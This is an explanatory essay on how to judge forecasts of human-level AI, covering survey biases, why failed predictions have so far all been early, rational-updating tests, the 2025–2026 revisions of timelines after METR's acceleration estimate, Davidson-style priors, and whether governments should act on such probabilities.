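It can also be rational to keep predicting that human-level AI is 20 years away. Suppose someone thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it hasn't already arrived. Their median estimate will always be 20 years away, so they would say 1980 in 1960 and 2000 in 1980.

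The people in such collections are also unusual. Muehlhauser looked at 65 predictions from a collection with the same origins and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who expected a long wait had less reason to write about it, and most early AI papers gave no date.

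AI Impacts roughly estimates that dates in public statements are less than a decade earlier than they would be in a survey, and that choosing people from groups who are enthusiastic about AI makes the dates around two decades earlier. The difference between groups was smaller in Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040, compared with 2048 for people from conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI.

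### Why every miss so far is an early one

Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions that can be shown wrong are those that were too early. A prediction that it would arrive by 2000, for example, failed when that year ended. If it arrives in 2030, a prediction of 2060 will have been 30 years too late, but nobody can show that yet.

Suppose ten people predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2000, 2010, 2020, 2030, 2035, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080, respectively. The table shows how accurate their predictions would be for three possible arrival years.

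| Arrival of human-level AI | Predictions too early | Predictions too late | Failed by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 7 | 3, all too early |
| 2040 | 5 | 5 | 3, all too early |
| 2085 | 10 | 0 | 3, all too early |

Most of these forecasters would have predicted too late a date if human-level AI arrived in 2027. They would be unbiased if it arrived in 2040, and all too early if it arrived in 2085. But at the end of 2026, their record is the same in all three cases, with three too early and none too late. If human-level AI then arrived in 2027, the other seven would turn out to be too late within a year.

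The share of predictions that have failed is more informative than the direction of the failures. If nine of the ten dates had passed, we would know that most of the predictions were too early. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failures among their 95 predictions, which left 80 that could still be right or too late.

A 1972 survey avoids part of the problem because it also recorded the answers of people who expected a long wait. Muehlhauser reports that it asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the first two groups were too early. They made up nearly 60% of respondents, so the typical answer was also too early.

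This is better evidence of a bias than a list of famous failures, but it covers only one generation's predictions about one event, so the errors may all reflect one shared mistake. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

Forecasts stated as probabilities have to be judged differently, because an event given a 50% chance of happening by a certain date should not have happened by then half the time. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked four groups of experts when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the groups' median answers fell between 2020 and 2024. Those years passed without such AI, but if 10% forecasts are calibrated, the event should not happen nine times out of ten. Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked for being too late as well as too early, and recent ones have more often been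 too late.

### Tasks and occupations

Since 2016, large numbers of AI researchers, including people who would never publish a prediction, have answered surveys about human-level AI. The questions are about when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, not when employers will adopt them. One version covers every task, and another covers every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

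| Survey | All tasks | Wait | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | More than 60 years later than for tasks |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

In 2023, asking researchers about occupations instead of tasks moved the date they predicted 69 years later. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that the survey assigned the two versions at random, so the researchers who answered each should have been similar. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

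Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap but suggest several possible reasons. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some researchers may have pictured physical work only when reading about occupations, or predicted adoption despite instructions not to. Only the tasks question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold back science.

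The answers were inconsistent in other ways too. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median researcher gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Part of this difference arises because the combined forecast is an average, so a minority who expect very early dates can raise the probability. Still, researchers don't seem to have a settled date in mind when they answer surveys.

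AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods lists a further round in 2024. The forecast mentioned earlier, that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, came from that round. The 2023 survey had put this 27 years away, in 2050. The two figures may combine people's answers differently, but they provide no evidence that researchers' dates for this milestone were getting earlier.

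### How a rational forecast changes

Forecasters can't learn how accurate their dates for human-level AI were until it arrives, but they can check whether they are changing their minds sensibly. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2040. If they already expect to say 50% next year, they should say 50% now. They can expect to change their mind, but the possible changes must balance. For instance, they might have an even chance of moving up to 60% or down to 20%. In symbols:

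Expected value of next year's probability = this year's probability

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used this idea to test economic forecasts. The test takes a series of forecasts of the same event, such as growth in a particular year, and checks whether each revision helps to predict the next:

Next revision = a + b × last revision + surprise

Both a and b should be zero. If b is positive, a rise tends to follow a rise, which suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly to news. If b is negative, they are overreacting and then correcting. Nordhaus found that economic forecasters tended to revise in the same direction several times in a row. The recession forecasts described earlier followed this pattern.

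*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) introduced a test that compares the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability with the fall in their uncertainty. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), the same quantity as in the Brier score for a base rate. For a rational forecaster, the sum should equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

For example, someone who gives an event a 20% chance has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. When they learn the outcome, they move up by 80 points one time in five (a squared change of 0.64) and down by 20 points four times in five (0.04). The average squared change is 0.16, the same as their initial uncertainty.

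Suppose someone's forecast goes from 20% to 60% and back, twice. The squared changes add up to 0.64, but the forecaster is no more certain than at the start, so they have probably been overreacting. If another person's forecast rises from 20% to 100% in 20 equal steps, the squared changes add up to only 0.032, while their uncertainty falls by 0.16, so they have probably been reacting too slowly. The rule holds only on average, so even a rational forecaster can occasionally follow either path.

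### Why a moving median can mislead

Unlike the probability of a fixed event, the median date for human-level AI can reasonably move in a predictable direction. Someone who always says "20 years" is still reasoning soundly, even though their median predictably moves a year later every year.

A small change in probabilities can also make a median jump. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 51% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 49% chance of arriving in 2060, so their median is 2030. If the next piece of news is equally likely to raise or lower the 2030 probability by five points, their median has a 50% chance of jumping to 2060 and otherwise stays at 2030. They should therefore expect their median to move 15 years later on average, even though the average change in the probabilities is zero.

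Even the probability of arrival by 2040 should fall slightly each year that human-level AI doesn't arrive. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who assumes a constant 3.4% chance per year gives a 38% chance of arrival by the end of 2040. If it hasn't arrived a year later, they give 36%, because one fewer year remains. The small chance that it arrives during that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances this decline. People who look back from a year in which human-level AI hasn't arrived see only the declines, so they should expect to find that rational forecasters' probabilities slowly fell.

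Rational forecasters should also expect some of their probabilities to rise a lot. Of the many events they give a 20% chance, up to a third could reach 60% at some point. If more than a third did, more than 20% of the events would happen, because events that reach 60% must happen 60% of the time. A single rise from 20% to 60% is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster was irrational.

The same is true if a thousand people raise their probabilities together after reading about the same new AI system, because they are all reacting to one piece of news. To tell whether they react too slowly, we would need many events with different news about each. Economists have this for growth, which they forecast for different years and countries, but the arrival of human-level AI is only one event.

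### The move to earlier dates since 2020

Forecasts of human-level AI have moved much earlier since 2020. On Metaculus, the median for a general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median as 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. It was still 2033 in February 2026, two years later than in February 2025. Expecting the date to keep getting earlier would have worked well in 2022, but not over the year from early 2025.

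Part of the change may come from who was forecasting. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AI meeting the same definition would exist by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group that had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Both groups are good at short-range forecasting, but their dates for roughly similar odds are nearly two decades apart. Samotsvety's forecast also came after the release of ChatGPT, and the group had given later dates in 2022.

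The date by which surveyed AI researchers expected human-level AI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. But the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, according to the original figures in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). If researchers had repeated the 45-year wait in 2022, the date would have moved to 2067.

The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The change in participants probably didn't cause this. The 2023 survey included researchers from more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the shift either. People who gave probabilities for fixed years expected a wait of 34 years, twice as long as people who gave years for fixed probabilities, but even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

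The researchers' combined probability of human-level AI by 2047 rose from below 50% in the 2022 survey to 50% in the 2023 survey. The passage of time can't explain this rise, because both forecasts were for the same date. The researchers seem to have changed their general view of AI much more than their views on specific tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year.

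### Moving later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, publishes revisions to its forecasts every few months. Its medians moved later during 2025, then earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explained the more recent change. The forecast was for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

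New measurements were part of the reason. AI's task time horizon had been growing faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success, but he lowered this to one year after using a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brought the date forward by about six months.

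A larger revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

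The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. A result that had less than a 4% chance under the model suggests that the model's range was too narrow, though this is only one result and METR's estimate is itself very uncertain.

Other people revised their forecasts after reading the same report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes several of these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including one by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, they reacted slowly to news, like the economists Nordhaus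 studied. But the importance of news is easier to judge in hindsight, and all these revisions depend on one report about one company.

### The Panel's revisions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a cleaner comparison because it asked the same people the same question twice. They forecast where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

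| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the first and second answers of 264 experts and superforecasters. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. The average rise after the news was small.

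These figures are better than median dates for testing revisions, because each person gave probabilities for the different levels in a fixed year, and the average of those probabilities should not drift predictably. But two rounds give only one revision. The rise in the average could mean that panellists had been too cautious in 2025, or just that AI then advanced faster than anyone could reasonably have expected. If the average keeps rising in later rounds, it will become more likely that panellists were slow to react.

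### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The latest forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, but they are about different things.

| Forecaster and date | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
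| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | General AI system that meets four tests, including robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
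| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do all tasks better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do all occupations better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

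Sarma and colleagues reported in April 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly gave central estimates in the 2030s, between the AI Futures Project's dates and the Panel's.

The Panel's date is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. A panellist might expect the technology in 2040 but think most of the Panel won't agree it exists until 2045. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* changed its description of an earlier result because readers could mistake a forecast of the Panel's conclusion for a plain probability. The Panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

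The AI Futures Project used several methods to reach its date of 2027. Extending the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027.

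These results agree closely but are not independent, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. If employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's figure is too high, several of the dates will be too early. Mowshowitz accepts most of the reasoning but thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

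Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave his forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. His median of 2040 for full automation could be right even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, since a company could automate its AI research long before machines do everyone's work. But they disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of similar AI before 2028.

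Results in the next two years will help show which of them is closer. If such AI arrives in 2027, Erdil will have given it a low probability, but a single event can't show whether his 20% was badly calibrated. If it hasn't arrived by 2029, the AI Futures Project's prediction will be one more that was too early, but it will be another two decades before anyone can say the same of the Panel's median of 2050.

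## Does a poor record justify a later date, or only a wider range?

A poor record can justify a later date, an earlier date or no change of date, depending on what was wrong with past forecasts. People use "discounting" for three different responses to such a record: correcting a bias, pulling the forecast towards an estimate they already held (a prior), or refusing to use the forecast when making policy.

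| Response | Effect on a forecast of 2035 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a bias | The date moves by the size of the usual error | Past errors on similar questions that mostly lean one way |
| Pulling towards a prior | The date moves part of the way to another estimate | A prior with real information behind it, and a measure of how far to trust the forecaster |
| Setting the forecast aside in policy | None, because officials decide without it | A reason why the forecast can't justify the decision, and a better way to decide |

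### When errors lean one way

If an expert's forecasts have been too early about as often as too late, the record justifies a wider range but not a later date. Suppose the real wait has been double the forecast as often as it has been half. If the expert now forecasts eight years, the wait could easily be four or 16, but the record gives no reason to move the central estimate from eight. If the real wait had nearly always been about one and a half times the forecast, 12 years would be a better estimate.

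Random errors can look like bias when people choose which forecasts to repeat. If human-level AI is 20 years away and 20 unbiased forecasters typically miss by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the earliest forecast will usually be about eight years. A newspaper that reports only that forecast will mislead its readers, but they can correct for this by looking at all 20 forecasts rather than by adding 12 years to each.

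People who argue for later AI dates often cite the incentives of company leaders. 80,000 Hours notes that these leaders are selected for optimism and that hype helps them raise money. They also know the most about unreleased systems and have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. An incentive to exaggerate suggests which direction a bias might run, but its size can be estimated only from their past forecasts.

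Todd's rule of thumb is that when leaders say something is six months away, it has taken six to 18 months. It is unclear how to apply this to longer forecasts. A forecast of two years would mean two to three years if the delay is at most a year whatever the horizon, but two to six years if the wait can be up to three times as long as forecast.

Self-selection among forecasters is easier to show than to correct. In October 2022 the forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to be unusually interested in AI, expected advanced AI between 2028 and 2040, depending on the definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares these forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed in the same month. The tournament's superforecasters, who had earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, gave a median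 of 2060 and a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. Its experts gave a median of 2046.

These dates fit the idea that people interested in AI expect it sooner, but they don't show which group is biased. People with little interest in AI may have missed relevant facts. The tournament's superforecasters gave lower probabilities than its experts to all four AI results described earlier, all of which happened. Hadshar concludes that the interpretation of the dates depends heavily on the reader's prior and on which group the reader trusts.

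The history of technology doesn't settle the direction either, since fusion power is later than forecast and cheap solar power came earlier. Failed predictions of human-level AI don't clearly favor a later date, because only predictions that were too early can have failed so far. Muehlhauser also found signs that AI researchers had learned from the failures of the 1960s and become more cautious. If today's experts have already moved their dates later for that reason, a reader who moves them later again is correcting for the same mistake twice.

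### Do benchmark errors carry over to human-level AI?

There is better data behind the case for moving dates earlier. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been much too low, and they concern AI itself, not fusion or solar panels. But a forecast of human-level AI depends on how far AI has to go as well as how fast it is improving:

Wait = remaining distance ÷ speed

Suppose forecasters expect a wait of 12 years, but AI improves one and a half times as fast as they assumed. The wait falls to eight years. If AI also has to improve one and a half times as much as they thought, the wait is 12 years again. Errors in benchmark forecasts are good evidence about how fast AI improves, but weak evidence about how much it still has to improve.

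High scores can make AI look closer to human level than it is. Sarma and colleagues describe a test in which researchers removed one answer option from questions in the MMLU benchmark. GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. They also cite a trial in which experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19% longer to finish their work, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but the trial shows that good test scores and enthusiastic users don't guarantee faster work.

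Uneven abilities make it even harder to judge how far AI is from human level. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI outperforms people in 80% of fields, it may be very close or very far, depending on what the other 20% involve.

But forecasters have also underestimated progress outside benchmarks. AI revenue grew faster than most of them expected, and AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, whose solutions can't have been in its training data. These results make it less likely that fast progress on benchmarks is just a product of the tests, but they are weak evidence about work that is physical or hard to check.

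Forecasters may have already corrected some of the error. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed researchers moved their date for human-level AI 13 years earlier. Anyone who moves the date even earlier is assuming that the researchers still underestimate the pace of progress, but the benchmark forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest's readers showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low.

Corrections based on a short record can also go out of date quickly. A reader who saw the AI Futures Project move its median forecasts to later dates during 2025 might have added another year or two to them, just before the group moved them earlier again.

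The record therefore gives some reason to raise near-term benchmark forecasts from groups whose forecasts have repeatedly been too low, and to slightly lengthen the timelines that company leaders announce. We can't use it to work out how many years to add to or subtract from a median forecast of 2050 for human-level AI.

### Pulling a forecast towards a prior

Distrusting a forecaster is different from believing the opposite of the forecast. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony justifies 80% belief in Mustard's guilt, but the remaining 20% isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

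Lohn writes about the risk of catastrophe, but the same method works for dates. Suppose an expert is 90% certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2040 and 10% certain that it won't, and a reader considers the expert 30% reliable. The reader multiplies both figures by 0.3, which leaves 27% of the weight on arrival by 2040, 3% on a later date and 70% on "don't know". Arrival by 2040 still has nine times the weight of a later date, so distrust alone hasn't changed the forecast. To change it, the reader needs other information to replace the 70%.

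A prior can provide that information. Suppose that before hearing from any expert, a reader's median estimate of the wait for human-level AI was 40 years. Since the wait could plausibly be five years or 500, it is convenient to work in log-years, the natural logarithm of the wait in years. The reader's prior is a bell curve on this scale with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.2, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 12 and 133 years.

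An expert now gives a median of eight years. If the expert's evidence is independent of the prior, the reader can combine the two by averaging their logarithms, with more weight on the narrower curve:

ln(combined median) = (ln 8 ÷ s² + ln 40 ÷ 1.2²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ 1.2²)

Here s is the spread the reader gives the expert's forecast, and a reader who trusts the expert less uses a larger s. If s is 0.5, the forecast has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5², or 4. The prior has a weight of about 0.7, so the forecast has about 85% of the total weight.

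| Spread given to the expert | Expert's share of the weight | Combined median | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 10 years | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 15.5 years | 1.6% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 26 years | 1.8% | 34% |
| Expert ignored | 0% | 40 years | 1.5% | 50% |

When the spread rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the median moves more than five years later, but the chance of arrival within three years goes up fourfold. That chance is still small, but it is higher because the reader is now less sure of everything, including that the next three years are safe. The chance of arrival falls only for periods longer than about five and a half years. In this example, therefore, distrusting the experts is a reason to worry more about the next three years.

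The median moves later only because the prior is later than the forecast and contains some information. With a flat prior, which favours no part of the log-year scale, the median stays at eight years however little the reader trusts the expert, but the chance of arrival within three years rises from 2.5% to 16% as the spread widens from 0.5 to 1.0. If the prior is earlier than the forecast, trusting the expert less moves the median earlier, as in the example of a steep trend above.

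Even a flat prior involves a choice of scale. A prior that is flat in log-years makes a wait of 10 to 20 years as likely as a wait of 100 to 200 years, while one that is flat in calendar years makes the longer wait ten times as likely. With the expert's spread at 1.0, the calendar-year prior would move the median from eight years to about 22, even though the reader might think that using it means having no opinion.

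The calculation also assumes that the expert hasn't already used the prior. An expert who knows how long other technologies took has probably allowed for that, and the calculation then counts the same history twice. A reader worried about this could average the two probability curves instead. With an expert spread of 0.5 and equal weights, that gives a median of about 13 years and a 2% chance within three years.

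### Where a prior could come from

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), tried to build a prior for artificial general intelligence, meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that researchers had not yet succeeded. Davidson then asked what probability this person should give to success by 2036.

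One simple answer is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that, after N failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2). If each year is an attempt, the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 imply a 1-in-66 chance for 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is far too high for such an ambitious goal. Its results also change if each month counts as an attempt.

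Davidson replaced the 2 with a number, m, based on what people knew about similar projects:

Chance of success in the next year = 1/(N + m)

The chance in the first year is then 1/m. Davidson preferred a value of about 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. His preferred value gives a 4% chance by 2036, and the ends of the range give about 1% and 9%.

This version weakens the common argument that decades of failure show human-level AI is far away. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the chance of success over the next 16 years from 94% to 20%. With m at 300, they cut it only from 5.1% to 4.2%, because someone who always expected a long search learns little from them. Davidson concludes that a chance much below 5% by 2036 has to come mainly from evidence other than the failures, or from a belief in 1956 that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

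To choose m, Davidson used reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the event in question. Open Philanthropy published a summary of the four classes and their weights:

| Reference class | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious scientific field | At least 1% | At least 7% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
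| Other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | Least |

Scientific fields have sometimes achieved great goals within decades. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, for example, but they had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Davidson admits to choosing such examples because they succeeded. But transformative technologies are very rare. Davidson counts only two cases in 10,000 years, farming and the Industrial Revolution. This would imply a tiny chance for any given year, but Davidson assumes that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. That assumption raises the chance for modern times to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 per year.

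Davidson then allowed for the fast growth of AI research. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year in a typical field and 11% in AI, each calendar year counts as almost three attempts, and the central estimate of the chance by 2036 rises to 8%. Counting growth in computing power instead raises it to 15%. After averaging these and other versions, and allowing some chance that the goal is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

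The 2021 figures are now too low even by Davidson's own method. The computing version assumed that spending on computation for the largest AI systems would rise to $1 billion by 2036, but by early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were discussing what might be learned from training runs costing $10 billion or more. In this method, more spending means more attempts per year and therefore a higher probability. Davidson offers the result as a starting point and not a forecast because the method deliberately leaves out how good AI systems have become.

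That omission makes this prior better suited to combining with an expert's forecast, because it repeats less of what the expert knows. It would also have less effect than its late dates suggest, because it is so wide. A bell curve in log-years that passes through 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 has a median of almost 900 years, but its spread is about 2.9. Combining it with the eight-year expert forecast, which has a spread of 1.0, gives a median of roughly 13 years, compared with 15.5 for the 40-year prior.

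### Which reference class fits?

People can reasonably disagree about which past cases resemble human-level AI, and Davidson's reviewers suggested many alternatives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the general problem of choosing comparison cases in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If an insurer compares a driver with a different set of drivers, the estimated accident risk might change by 20%, which is tolerable. Choosing comparison cases is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done before. A forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

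Human-level AI is less like any past event than a Greek exit from the euro would have been, so estimates based on past events vary widely. Davidson's plausible estimates for 2036 differ by a factor of 18. Using several reference classes, as Davidson did, prevents one convenient comparison from deciding the result, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give each class.

Davidson's method reduces the weight on any version that made success by 2020 very likely, but the record so far does little to decide between the more pessimistic versions. Sixty-four years of failure had a 61% probability under a version with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, and a 94% probability under one with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000. Those failures shift the odds towards the more pessimistic of the two by a factor of only about 1.5. A reader who thought the two equally likely in 1956 would still have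 given the more optimistic one a 39% chance in 2020.

A reader who moves an expert's date later because "big technologies take a long time" is also using a reference class, usually without naming it. If the reader named it, others could ask why it includes fusion power but not the atomic bomb.

### Should governments ignore the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and people who lose out are entitled to know why, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% isn't a good enough reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to people making such forecasts or to companies using them.

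Past cases can justify a probability, as they do in car insurance, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is enough like extinction by AI. A well-tested theory can also justify one. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments will respond to it. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on their own judgement, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

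Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably identify the better forecaster by Brier score.

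The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one in a hundred of those questions has a true probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand questions would probably be enough. Researchers could therefore test people on rare events in general, but they would still have to show that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures carries over to extinction.

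Parts of this argument apply less to timelines. The disputed probabilities are often 20% or 50%, so the difficulty of scoring very rare events matters less. Forecasters can also point to trends in computing power and AI performance that others can check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI milestones are easier to forecast than extinction, and that someone's success at forecasting past milestones is evidence about their future forecasts. But surveys of AI researchers show that opinions about dates also differ widely.

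Their main objection to timelines is about how the forecast events are defined. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the 96% but saw little reason to act on it, because the question defined intelligence by results in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. 80,000 Hours similarly criticizes Metaculus's separate question on general AI for requiring robotic skills that remote office work doesn't need, but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. An official could have an accurate date for either event and still not know when AI would replace many workers.

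In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that everyone makes forecasts, whether or not they attach numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and Hickman asks by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were "negligible", a word that readers will interpret in different ways. Officials who ignore a stated probability still have to act on some view of the future, and nobody can check a view they haven't stated.

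Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) adds that even a weakly held opinion is clearest as a number. Someone may say 50% because they know that a coin is fair or because they know nothing about it. Listeners who want to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and dispute only whether governments should act on such numbers.

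Hickman, who worked for Metaculus at the time, cites its forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that probabilities are useful. The forecast probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators contradicted each other, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, so this example doesn't rebut their argument about extinction.

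Hickman's point about unstated forecasts is stronger for timelines, because some policies take years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues note that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration. A government that waits to begin until AI has displaced large numbers of workers is relying on a forecast it hasn't had to defend, that the change will be slow or far off.

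Officials don't always need a precise probability, though. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if human-level AI arrived within ten years, but would otherwise be useless. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of arrival is above 5%, so a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 60% should both support it. If the programme cost $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%, and only the second forecaster should support it. Unreliable forecasts can therefore be good enough to justify precautions that are cheap relative to the harm they would prevent, but too weak to justify expensive ones.

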